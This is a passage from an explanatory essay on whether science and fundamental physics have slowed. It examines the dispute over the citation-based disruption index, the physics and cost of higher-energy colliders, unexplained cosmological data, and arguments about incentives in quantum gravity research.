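The first factor depends only on papers that cite the one being scored, and always lies between −1 and 1. The second shrinks towards zero as R grows. Average scores should therefore drift towards zero as reference lists lengthen, whatever happens to the quality of ideas. The fall from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences fits this well.

An earlier study of collaboration between distant co-authors described the DNA paper as highly disruptive and contrasted it with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scores slightly below zero. Petersen and colleagues note that the DNA paper had 6 references and the genome paper had 452.

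They also tested the effect on the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published both ordinary articles and a longer online format between 2011 and 2015. The two formats differed little except in length and number of references, and the comparison supported their claim that longer reference lists lower the score. In a separate analysis of 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 that controlled for these biases, disruptiveness rose slightly after 2005.

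Park and colleagues had tried to correct for this problem by subtracting a paper's number of references from R. Petersen and colleagues reply that this subtracts far too little. If a paper has 30 references and 3,000 later papers cite at least one of them, subtracting 30 from 3,000 changes almost nothing. This objection seems right, but longer reference lists can't explain the whole trend, since they move scores towards zero without changing their sign. Petersen and colleagues attribute another part of the trend to habits like self-citation, which increase B.

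### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answered Holst and colleagues in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* by adopting their methods. They used SciSciNet and excluded every paper without references, and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. That drop is larger than the change in the share of women on research teams (13.56 points) but much smaller than the growth in team size (27.96).

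Park and colleagues also ran their critics' statistical model on the original Web of Science data. The model adjusts for papers without references and for several changes in publishing, and the disruption score still fell by 0.082. They call this a large decline, about equal to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

That comparison shows how unreliable the raw scores are. The average physical science paper of 1945 scored 0.36, nearly three times the average for Nobel-winning papers, and nobody thinks ordinary papers in 1945 were that good. Even in the reply, most of the drop disappears after adjustment, since the adjusted decline of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the raw fall in the physical sciences.

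Whether the remainder is large depends on the scale. Most papers score very close to zero, so a change of 0.082 is enough to lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. Petersen and colleagues had already criticised another team for using percentiles, because percentiles make tiny differences between crowded scores look large. Statistical significance doesn't show that the remainder is large either, since almost any difference will be significant with more than 20 million papers.

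The reply is more convincing about the quality of the critics' data. SciSciNet contains about three times as many papers without references as Web of Science, and Park and colleagues traced much of the excess to material that isn't research, such as millions of editorials, obituaries, reviews and books, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such items fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could produce a false decline even if no references were missing from the data. Park and colleagues also searched Web of Science for the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand. It held 48, of which 45 had proper reference lists, and the original study had excluded the other three.

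So the hand check provides little evidence about errors in the original data. But it also doesn't show what the 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in Web of Science are, and outsiders can't easily find out because that database is closed.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique now had a milder title, in which artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, his team concludes only that the 2023 study gives no reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, not that it is becoming more so. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 independent studies that found declining disruptiveness. Many of these use the same index and would share its flaws, though some rely on text or on how often new firms displace old ones.

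The two teams still disagree about the Web of Science data. Holst told The Economist that his team had reconstructed the original dataset and that the critique holds there too, while Funk said they had reconstructed it improperly. In their essay *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026), two specialists in research on research, do not take a side and blame much of the confusion on closed data. By late October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, thought a compromise might be emerging. The most likely compromise is that disruptiveness, as the index measures it, has fallen by much less than the 2023 study reported.

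### Crowded fields

A decline could have a cause unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, according to an older study. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to find out what happens when a field publishes more papers each year.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) reports that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations become concentrated on papers that are already famous. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 50,000 papers a year they received 11.9%, and at 100,000 they received 16.7%. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less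 from year to year, and new papers were less likely to disrupt earlier ones.

Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face more papers than they can read rely on the well-known ones. A new idea normally gains followers slowly, as a few people read about it and tell others. In a crowded field, it competes with thousands of other new papers for the same readers, who pass over most ideas without considering them properly. The few papers that did become among the most cited in large fields tended to rise suddenly.

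On this account, progress is limited by attention, and people may still be producing excellent ideas that their colleagues never notice. Adding researchers would make the problem worse because they would write more papers. On the depletion account, extra researchers would still help, but each advance would take more resources than the last.

The main results don't depend on the disruption index, so missing reference lists don't inflate them in the same way. But they are still correlations. Large fields are often mature, and a mature field might cite its classics because they remain the best work available. Attention is also a less plausible bottleneck for the most famous problems, since a credible proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have found readers however many papers appeared that week.

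Park and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis. They found that scientists increasingly cite the same papers, older papers and their own papers, and that each habit is associated with less disruptive work. They suspect that researchers spend too much time writing and too little time reading, a problem that better incentives could fix.

### What a real decline would mean for a ceiling

Even a real fall in the index would be weak evidence that problems had become too hard for people. The index measures whether new work displaces old work, which has little to do with how hard the work was. A proof of a famous conjecture leaves earlier theorems as true and useful as before, so mathematicians will probably keep citing them alongside the proof. An experiment that confirms an established theory is also likely to get a low score, however hard it was to perform. And if physicists had no new measurements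 that contradicted their current theory, they would keep citing it whether or not they were capable of finding a better one.

The index may not measure originality well. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that a paper can score 0.33 on the basis of only three relevant later papers, if two cite it but not its sources and the third cites both. They reanalysed data from a study of ageing scientists and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of disruptive papers in 2010, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for instance by replacing international references with local ones. Funk himself, quoted by Curry, concedes that citations are a long way from the ideas he would like to measure. Asking physicists to rate past discoveries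 avoids the use of citations, but it has its own biases.

Funk and his co-authors argue against the explanation that each field is simply running out of easy discoveries. If that were so, old fields should have declined earlier than young ones, but all the broad fields declined in similar ways. The same reasoning counts against a cognitive ceiling, since it would be a strange coincidence if sociology and physics both reached the limits of the human mind in the same decades.

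However, we would also expect similar declines from a fault in the measurement, because database errors and longer reference lists affect every field. The four fields are also so broad that each mixes old specialities with new ones, which could hide the differences that depletion predicts. In their reply, Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery. This helps to show, as they intend, that the decline isn't purely mechanical. But depletion would produce roughly the same pattern, with a young field becoming more disruptive while older ones become less so, and the evidence therefore weakens their argument against depletion.

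The steady number of highly disruptive papers could be a sign of a ceiling. The scientific workforce grew many times over, and a discovery ceiling would mean that the extra researchers added few or no breakthroughs. There are at least two more ordinary explanations. First, a paper gets a high score only if later researchers abandon its predecessors, and a community can probably reorganise itself around only so many new ideas at once, however many good ones it has. Second, the count includes papers with a score of exactly 1, so it might be steady partly because it includes a steady number of papers whose reference lists are missing.

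## Particle physics since the Standard Model

Citation scores can't show whether fundamental physics has slowed, but particle physics has had few enough major discoveries to list. The last major component of the Standard Model was a theory of the strong force, which binds quarks inside protons and neutrons. Theorists worked out the theory's key property in 1973. By then they had predicted most of the elementary particles that experimenters would find over the next four decades.

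| Year | Discovery | Earlier prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Charm quark | 1970 |
| 1975 | Tau, a heavy relative of the electron | None in the Standard Model of the time |
| 1977 | Bottom quark | 1973 |
| 1979 | Gluon, the carrier of the strong force | Early 1970s |
| 1983 | W and Z bosons, the carriers of the weak force | 1960s |
| 1995 | Top quark | 1973 |
| 1998 | Neutrino oscillations | Around 1960, but not part of the Standard Model |
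| 2000 | Tau neutrino | Soon after the tau's discovery |
| 2012 | Higgs boson | 1964 |

The Higgs boson, part of the mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, took the longest to find. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, discovered it in July 2012, 48 years after theorists predicted it.

Neutrino oscillations are the only discovery in the table that the original Standard Model could not accommodate. Neutrinos come in three kinds, and underground detectors showed that they change from one kind to another as they travel. They can do this only if they have mass, but in the original model they have none. Live Science credits the winners of the 2015 Nobel Prize with opening up "a new realm in particle physics". But the discovery has not led to a new theory. Theorists know more than one way to add neutrino masses to the Standard Model, and no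 experiment has yet shown which is right.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which found the Higgs boson, collides protons at a total energy of 13.6 TeV. One TeV is 1,000 GeV, and one GeV is slightly more than the energy contained in a proton's mass. Many theorists expected the LHC to find other new particles too, especially the heavier partners that supersymmetry proposes for every known particle. So far, the LHC has produced dozens of new combinations of known quarks, but no new elementary particle besides the Higgs. Digital Journal's *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (2026) reported that the collider shut down in mid-2026 for a four-year upgrade and will not produce new collisions until about 2030. CERN expects the upgraded machine to produce ten times as many collisions.

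Experimenters kept finding things after 1973, but most of these discoveries confirmed ideas that theorists already had. Results that contradicted the Standard Model became rare.

### How physicists rate past discoveries

The entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to measure the decline in *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) by showing physicists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asking which had contributed more to scientific understanding. A pair might be the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. According to Slashdot's excerpt of the article, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen then grouped the discoveries by the decade they were made in and estimated how often physicists would choose a discovery from one decade over one from another.

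The decade of the 1900s scored poorly, partly because the Nobel committee was still deciding what the prize was for. One early award, for example, went to a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. The 1910s, 1920s and 1930s scored highest, and every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s scored lower than all three. Scores partially recovered in the 1960s because of the cosmic microwave background and the Standard Model.

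Collison and Nielsen wrote that they stopped at the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize. That count looks too low, since at least five had won physics prizes by 2018: Bose–Einstein condensates (an ultracold state of matter, 1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015). Most were major experimental achievements that agreed with existing theory.

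Recent work has also had less time to win prizes or prove its importance. People have had a century to apply quantum mechanics to chemistry, lasers and computer chips. The wait for a Nobel Prize is also growing, and Physics Today reports that it is growing fastest in physics. Santo Fortunato and colleagues calculated in 2014 that 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with 60% since 1985. The delay could mean that the committee finds little recent work worth honouring, or that there are more deserving discoveries than prizes. National Geographic notes that Martin Rees draws the opposite conclusion from those who see the delay as a sign of decline.

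This objection is a good reason to ignore the missing 1990s, but it doesn't explain the rest of the chart. The scores had already dropped in the 1940s, and there had been about 70 years for the importance of that decade's discoveries to become clear. Chemistry and medicine did not show a similar decline in the same survey, even though the delay between discovery and prize has also been growing in those fields.

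A more serious problem is that later physics builds on quantum mechanics. Respondents had good reason to rate a foundation above later work, and, as Horgan says of relativity, people can discover a foundation only once. The survey therefore supports the claim that the largest discoveries have become rarer, but in its results the change comes in the 1940s, well before the Standard Model was complete. Depletion would explain that at least as well as a cognitive ceiling would.

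### Why low energies reveal little about high ones

The missing-experiments explanation starts from the relation between energy and distance. Every particle behaves partly like a wave, and its wavelength gets shorter as its energy rises. A probe cannot resolve details much smaller than its wavelength, so exploring a distance d takes an energy of roughly

E ≈ ħc / d

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. At 1 TeV, d is about 2 × 10^−19 metres, several thousand times smaller than a proton. Creating a new particle of mass M also takes an energy of at least Mc².

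A particle too heavy to create can still have a slight influence on processes at lower energies. As a rule of thumb, it changes their results by a fraction of about

(E / M)²

with M expressed as an energy. In an experiment at 1 TeV, a new particle at 10 TeV would change the result by about 1%, and one at 1,000 TeV by about one part in a million. The Planck energy, where physicists expect to need a quantum theory of gravity, is about 1.22 × 10^19 GeV. A particle with that mass would change the result by less than one part in 10^32. The true effect also depends on how strongly the new particle interacts, and is often smaller still.

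Radioactivity is a historical example. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi described beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, using a single measured constant. The W boson, which is about 86 times as heavy as a proton, carries the force behind this decay, but Fermi's equations worked without it. For decades, physicists could measure the constant ever more accurately without learning much about the W. But they could calculate that Fermi's theory would give impossible probabilities at energies above a few hundred GeV, so they knew that something new had to appear by that energy.

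The search for the Higgs boson came with a similar guarantee. Without the Higgs, the Standard Model's equations would have broken down at around 1 TeV, so the LHC was bound to find either the Higgs or something else that played the same role. With the Higgs included, the equations stay consistent up to energies far beyond the reach of any proposed collider. For the first time in decades, particle physicists have no calculation showing at what energy they must find something new, and the next particle could be just above the LHC's reach or a trillion times heavier.

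This insulation between energy scales has exceptions. If the Standard Model forbids a process, even a tiny effect would stand out. Physicists have monitored tens of thousands of tonnes of water for decades without seeing a proton decay. Neutrino masses may be another exception. In a popular family of theories, a neutrino's mass is roughly v²/M, where v is a constant associated with the Higgs field (246 GeV) and M is the mass of an undiscovered heavy particle. A neutrino mass of 0.05 electronvolts, about what oscillations suggest, would make M around 10^15 GeV. But M could be far smaller if neutrinos interact only weakly with the Higgs field, so the measurement doesn't identify the particle, or even show that it exists.

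On this account, a much abler theorist would gain little, because the rival theories differ only at energies that no experiment has reached.

### What higher energies cost

A circular collider uses magnets to keep particles on a curved path, and faster particles are harder to bend. For a proton near the speed of light,

energy in GeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in metres

The LHC's magnets reach about 8.1 tesla, and their bending radius is about 2,800 metres. This allows an energy of 6,800 GeV per proton, or 13.6 TeV when two protons collide head-on. With the same magnets, doubling the energy would require a ring twice the size.

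The Planck energy is about 9 × 10^14 times the LHC's collision energy. Scaling up the LHC's 27 km ring by that factor would make it roughly 2,600 light-years around, or 260 with magnets ten times as strong. These estimates are too optimistic because particles radiate energy as they circle the ring. At a fixed magnetic field, the fraction of energy lost on each lap grows with the square of the energy. That fraction is about a billionth at the LHC, but a proton at the Planck energy would lose nearly all its energy long before finishing a lap.

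A higher-energy collider has to be larger and also produce more collisions. The chance that a collision produces something interesting falls roughly with the square of the energy, so a machine with ten times the energy needs about 100 times as many collisions to get the same number of useful events.

The leading proposal for a successor to the LHC is CERN's Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new tunnel 90.7 km long. Its initial version, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, at up to about 365 GeV, less than 3% of the LHC's energy. Electrons are so light that they radiate about 10 trillion times as much as protons of the same energy in the same ring, which makes high energies impractical. But electrons have no known internal parts, so their collisions are much cleaner and easier to measure than proton collisions.

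The FCC-ee would therefore search for new physics mainly through precision. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) projects that it would produce about 6 trillion Z bosons and 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years. CERN's previous electron–positron collider, which closed in 2000, recorded about 17 million Z bosons. Random error falls in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so 350,000 times as many Z bosons could make some measurements about 600 times as precise. Because a heavy particle's effect falls with the square of its mass, this would extend the search to masses about 24 times higher. The actual gain would be smaller, since more collisions do not remove errors in the detectors or in the theoretical calculations.

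A proton collider could later use the same tunnel. According to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), Europe's 2020 strategy called for studying a collider of at least 100 TeV. With the LHC's magnets, a 90.7 km ring would reach only about 46 TeV, so 100 TeV would require magnets more than twice as strong. Proton collisions would begin around 2070 under the timetable in the *Snowmass'21 Accelerator Frontier Report* (2022).

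Nobody has approved either machine. In May 2026 the CERN Council named the FCC-ee as its preferred next project, and CERN (2026) says the Council aims to be ready to decide by 2028. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion and says the machine could start in the late 2040s, several years after the LHC is due to close. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, describes the science as settled but not the funding. The Council's president, Fountas (2026), in *Regrouping for success*, counts €3 billion in a draft European Union budget and €860 million in private pledges, together about a quarter of the cost. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, doubts whether the project is affordable. If the full version proves unfeasible, the Council's fallback is a smaller one.

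Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). Its 83 km ring in Texas would have reached about three times the LHC's energy. If the FCC's proton collider opens on the timetable above, physicists will get a machine that powerful more than 75 years after the cancellation.

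This is fairly good evidence that a lack of money has held back experiments, as Rescher's account of increasingly expensive instruments would suggest, but weaker evidence that it has held back theory. Canelli thinks the Texas machine would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier, but nobody knows whether it would have found anything else.

### When new data did arrive

If a lack of data is holding theory back, theory should advance once new data arrive, as it did in the middle of the twentieth century. Accelerators and cosmic-ray experiments found dozens of unexpected particles. In 1964, theorists proposed that many of them were combinations of quarks, and a full theory of the strong force followed within a decade.

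Cosmology offers a more recent test. In 1998, two teams found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which meant that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. They could already describe it with the cosmological constant, a term Einstein had added to his equations in 1917. This term, whose strength is set by a single number, fitted the new observations well.

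Explaining the number has been much harder. The simplest estimate from quantum theory makes the energy of empty space about 10^120 times too large, and physicists have not agreed on why the real value is so small. In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, Horgan calls the universe's accelerating expansion the "lone exception" to a pattern of recent discoveries that only extend existing theories. He thinks it could lead to a new paradigm but is so far just an odd twist in big bang cosmology. A shortage of experiments doesn't easily explain the lack of agreement, because theorists have had these surprising data since 1998.

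Gravitational waves were less of a challenge to theory, because Einstein had predicted these ripples in space-time in 1916 and the waves detected in 2015 from two merging black holes matched his theory. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from two merging neutron stars reached Earth less than two seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years. Gravitational waves must therefore travel at the speed of light to within about one part in 10^15. This one measurement ruled out many of the alternative theories of gravity that physicists had invented to explain dark energy.

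Dark energy may not be constant. In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published measurements based on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with observations of supernovae and the microwave background, the measurements suggested that dark energy is getting weaker. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team used, and physicists usually want 5 before they claim a discovery. Theorists have studied changing forms of dark energy since the 1980s, so if the result holds up, they will have many candidates and will need better data to choose between them.

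The muon, another heavy relative of the electron, seemed for years to offer a similar opening. It acts like a tiny magnet, and every kind of particle, including any that physicists haven't discovered, slightly alters the magnet's strength. The effect of a heavy particle grows with the square of the mass of the particle being measured, so the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to it as the electron is. By 2021, experiments at two American laboratories, Brookhaven and Fermilab, had together found a value 4.2 standard deviations above the accepted prediction. Many theorists proposed new particles to explain the gap.

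The gap then closed because theorists revised the prediction. The hardest part to calculate is the contribution of quarks and gluons. Physicists had estimated it from measurements of electron–positron collisions, but these measurements disagreed with one another, and other groups had begun to calculate the contribution directly on supercomputers. In May 2025 the international group that publishes the accepted prediction switched to the supercomputer results, and the discrepancy disappeared. Fermilab's final measurement, published a month later, was accurate to 127 parts per billion, about four times as precise as the prediction. Progress here was limited by years of difficult calculation more than by a lack of new data or ideas. Calculation may also be the constraint for certain rare decays of particles containing bottom quarks, where LHC measurements have disagreed with predictions for more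 than a decade and physicists are unsure how far to trust the predictions.

These cases suggest that the missing-experiments explanation needs to be more specific. New data advance theory when they conflict with it and are detailed enough to favour one replacement over another. Gravitational waves did not conflict with general relativity, and observations of dark energy have so far yielded little more than one number. This argument could become circular, because a defender could dismiss any data that failed to produce a new theory as the wrong kind. The many particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s are at least an example of data that met both conditions.

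### Data without a settled theory

Dark matter has gone unexplained even longer than dark energy. Galaxies rotate, and clusters of galaxies hold together, as if the universe contained about five times as much unseen matter as ordinary matter. Astronomers had strong evidence for this by the end of the 1970s, and measurements of the cosmic microwave background have since confirmed it independently. Most physicists think dark matter consists of unknown particles, but no detector has found them.

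One possible explanation for the slowdown is that physicists still lack the data they need to choose between theories. All the firm evidence for dark matter comes from its gravity, from which physicists can infer how much there is and where, but almost nothing about what it is made of. Candidates range from particles far lighter than an electron to small black holes, with masses spanning around 70 powers of ten. A brilliant theorist could propose more candidates but could not identify the right one from existing observations.

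The other reading is that the important clues are already available but nobody has been able to interpret them, as once happened with Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He had already predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he proposed another unseen planet near the Sun, but no such planet existed. Einstein explained the shift in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier reported it, with a new theory of gravity that he had developed mostly by thinking about acceleration and the speed of light.

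The case of Mercury's orbit shows that ability can be what limits progress even when the data have long been available. That limit wasn't permanent, since a person eventually solved the problem. Dark energy has gone unexplained for about half as long as Mercury's orbit did, so the delay is not yet unusual. Critics of string theory and of academic hiring would add that theorists might have done better under different incentives.

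Besides dark matter and dark energy, physicists cannot explain about 25 numbers in the Standard Model, including the particle masses, which they have to measure because the theory does not predict them. For instance, nobody knows why the muon is 206.8 times as heavy as the electron. A theory that predicted this ratio and the other numbers, without adjustable numbers of its own, would be convincing even without data from a new collider. Theorists have looked for such a theory for half a century. They may have failed because it is too hard to find, or because some of the numbers are accidents of the universe's early history and no such theory exists.

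## Quantum gravity and the incentives of theorists

The Standard Model leaves out gravity, which physicists still describe with Einstein's general theory of relativity. In that theory, matter curves space-time, and the curvature is gravity. But matter obeys quantum theory, in which a particle can be in a combination of two places, and general relativity has no rule for how space-time curves in that case. Physicists have been looking for a quantum theory of gravity for about 70 years. Most of this work needs little more than pen and paper, so if theorists' ability or working conditions have held physics back, the effect should be visible here.

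### Where the usual method fails

Physicists usually build a quantum theory of a force by treating its field as a collection of ripples that behave like particles. For electromagnetism these particles are photons, and for gravity they would be gravitons. To calculate how two particles scatter off each other, theorists add up a series of terms that represent more and more complicated exchanges. Many terms are infinite because they include exchanges at every energy, however high.

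In electromagnetism, the infinities affect only a few quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge. Theorists replace these with measured values, and every other result is then finite. This fails for gravity, because gravity gets stronger as energy rises. Each term differs in size from the one before by a factor of roughly

(E / E_P)²

where E is the energy of the collision and E_P is the Planck energy. Further terms keep bringing new kinds of infinity, and removing each kind takes another measured constant. The series never ends, so no finite set of measurements is enough.

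The problem hardly matters at the energies colliders reach, because the factor is so small that theorists can keep the first term or two and ignore the rest. For two objects a metre apart, the quantum correction to Newton's gravitational energy is about 3 parts in 10^70. In *Visions in Quantum Gravity* (2024), a report on a workshop held by the Nordita institute, the physicist Roberto Percacci argues that a quantum theory of falling apples therefore already exists. The theory breaks down near the Planck energy, where each term is about as large as the one before it. Physicists expect energies that high at the very beginning of the universe and deep inside black holes.

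Black holes also provide a theoretical test. In the 1970s, Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out that a black hole has an entropy, a measure of how many hidden arrangements its parts could have, equal to

S = A / 4

where A is the area of its surface in units of about 2.6 × 10^−70 square metres, the Planck length squared. A quantum theory of gravity should identify these arrangements and reach the same number by counting them. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so passing this test only shows that one piece of theory agrees with another.

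### String theory and loop quantum gravity

*Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) traces the two best-known programmes to different ways of applying quantum theory to gravity. String theory grew out of the ripple method. It replaces point particles with tiny strings, and each way a string can vibrate corresponds to a different particle. One of these vibrations has the properties of a graviton, so string theory includes gravity automatically. The infinities arise because point particles meet at a single point. Strings instead join smoothly over a small region, which appears to make each term in the series finite.

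The mathematician Peter Woit points out in *String Theory: An Evaluation* (2001) that the series as a whole diverges, so it can only approximate some fuller theory that nobody has defined.

The standard versions of string theory need nine dimensions of space, six of them curled up too small to see. The particles and forces we would observe depend on the shape of those six. In 2005 the physicist Lee Smolin put the number of possible versions at more than 10^300, and theorists have no agreed way to pick the one that describes our universe.

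String theorists have had more success with black holes. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the arrangements of an idealized, highly charged black hole and got A/4 exactly. The following year, Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory with gravity inside a certain kind of space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on that space's boundary, which has one dimension fewer. Every quantity in one theory has a counterpart in the other, so theorists can turn an intractable calculation about gravity into a manageable one without it. But the best-understood examples need negatively curved space, and our universe, whose expansion is accelerating, doesn't have that shape.

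Loop quantum gravity doesn't start with ripples on a fixed background. Its founders applied quantum rules to the geometry of space itself and found that areas come in discrete steps:

A = 8πγ × (Planck length)² × √(j(j + 1))

Here j is ½, 1, 1½ and so on, and a larger surface adds up many such contributions. The theory does not fix the constant γ. Theorists usually choose γ so that a black hole's entropy equals A/4, which makes that result less impressive than Strominger and Vafa's. With that choice, the smallest possible area is roughly 10^−69 square metres, far too small to detect. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has clearly shown how these grains of area combine into the smooth space-time of general relativity.

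Percacci thinks it makes little sense to compare the achievements of string theory and loop quantum gravity. String theorists usually start from a smooth space-time, while obtaining one is a major goal for loop theorists.

Physicists as a whole are undecided. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of a physics magazine, for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. String theory got 18.9% and loop quantum gravity 12.7%, while 17.7% thought that gravity isn't quantum at all and 28.7% had no opinion. The poll was open to anyone, so the exact figures mean little. But *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) found about the same support for string theory, 21%, at a specialist conference in 2024. Just over half the respondents there chose "other" or had no opinion.

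### The case against the profession

Smolin, who works on loop quantum gravity, blames the way universities choose physicists. His essay *Why No 'New Einstein'?* (2005) argues that a young theorist who joins a large programme gains powerful senior patrons, and that applying known techniques produces more papers and citations than inventing new ones. Someone who starts a new line of research must develop the idea and the tools together, publishes less, and looks worse to a hiring committee. Smolin's best example is the foundations of quantum mechanics, which got almost no American support for decades. Quantum information later became a fast-moving field, which showed that important results had been there to find all along.

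Woit describes the same pressure on string theorists. He writes that starting on an untested idea looked to a young researcher like "a quick route to professional suicide", and that many people worked on string theory without believing in it. Following fashion had worked until the 1970s, he explains, because experimenters regularly found something unexpected, theorists rushed to explain it, and the data soon showed who was right. After 1974 the surprises mostly stopped, but theorists kept following fashion. On this account, the incentives did little harm until the experiments ran short, so the incentive explanation partly depends on the lack of experiments.

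In Backreaction's *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that theorists mistake attractive mathematics for evidence and can build careers on papers about things nobody will ever observe. She also describes a vicious circle in which costly experiments lead to fewer discoveries, and fewer discoveries lead to less of the new technology that might make experiments cheaper. Her remedy is to work on inconsistencies between existing theories, which have led to breakthroughs before. This is sensible advice, but string theorists took up the conflict between gravity and quantum theory because it is such an inconsistency.

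### What string theorists reply

The facts about hiring are in dispute. In *String and M-theory*, Duff (2011) responds to a newspaper's claim that only three of the hundreds of American research appointments since 1990 had gone to people outside string theory. He reports that people outside string theory received 7 of the 12 appointments since 1990 in his department at Imperial College London, and the last two permanent posts in theoretical physics at Michigan, where he had worked before. This refutes the newspaper's claim, but Smolin's claim, quoted in First Things' *String orthodoxy*, was about theorists pursuing rival approaches to fundamental physics. Many physicists who don't work on string theory don't work on its rivals either, so Duff's count doesn't refute this narrower claim. Duff also concedes that string theory suffers from pressure to conform, especially in the United States,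 though no more than other subjects.

Duff's more damaging reply is that he searched Smolin's book, *The Trouble with Physics*, for a falsifiable prediction from any of string theory's rivals and found only hints and promises. Thomas Van Riet, a string theorist at the Nordita workshop, argues that this difficulty is unavoidable because any quantum theory of gravity will have only tiny effects at the energies experiments can reach. If he is right, more jobs for loop theorists would not have produced a test.

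In a newer review, *Asymptotically safe quantum gravity and its phenomenology*, Eichhorn (2026) is more hopeful about another rival, asymptotic safety. In this approach, the strength of gravity stops growing at very high energies, which would leave only a few constants to measure. Eichhorn expects it to yield predictions for particle physics, black holes and cosmology that current or near-future observations could check.

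String theory has at least produced precise mathematics. In 1991 physicists used it to count certain curves on a six-dimensional shape and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians using conventional methods had got 2,682,549,425, but after finding an error in their computer program they arrived at the physicists' number. Maldacena's correspondence has also helped physicists study the hot plasma of quarks and gluons that colliders produce. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, argued in *Guest Post* (2007) that the field's record looks like healthy science, in which people identified the important problems and solved them when the right tools became available.

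These results show that string theorists are able, but too many able people may still have been working on the same thing. According to Smolin's essay, researchers outside the United States pursued alternatives to string theory much more vigorously, and Canada had opened an institute for independent work on foundations. Capable people have therefore been paid to work on the alternatives for decades, and none of the alternatives has a confirmed prediction. This counts against the idea that American hiring is the main obstacle, though the right approach could be one that no country has funded.

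Other physicists did well in the same period. *Trouble with Physics?* (2007), a review of Smolin's book, objects that the book ignores many remarkable discoveries, especially at temperatures near absolute zero. The physicists who made them worked in the same universities and competed for jobs under similar rules, but they also had experiments they could afford to run. Their success suggests that bad incentives alone don't stop a field.

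### When a star scientist dies

There is good causal evidence from biomedicine that eminent scientists deter newcomers, though no one has run an experiment on the hiring of quantum gravity theorists. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used software that groups papers by subject to define 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, then matched these with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

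The method compares how publishing changed over the same years in subfields with a death and in matched subfields. If papers by outsiders rose 12% after a death and 3% in the matched subfields, the death would account for roughly nine percentage points of the rise. Deaths make a good natural experiment because their timing has little to do with the state of a subfield. About two-fifths of the deaths studied were sudden, and the core results also held when Azoulay and colleagues analysed sudden and expected deaths separately.

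| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| All authors | +5% (not clearly different from zero) |
| The star's former co-authors | −21% |
| Everyone else | +9% |
| Everyone else, papers in the most-cited 1% | +38% |
| Everyone else, where the star was highly cited | +13% |
| Everyone else, where the star was less cited | +4% (not clearly different from zero) |

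Most of the extra papers came from people new to the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research and mostly did not cite the star.

Deliberate obstruction is an unlikely cause. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. The star's allies may matter too, since newcomers seemed to enter a field less often when the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels, though this result is less certain.

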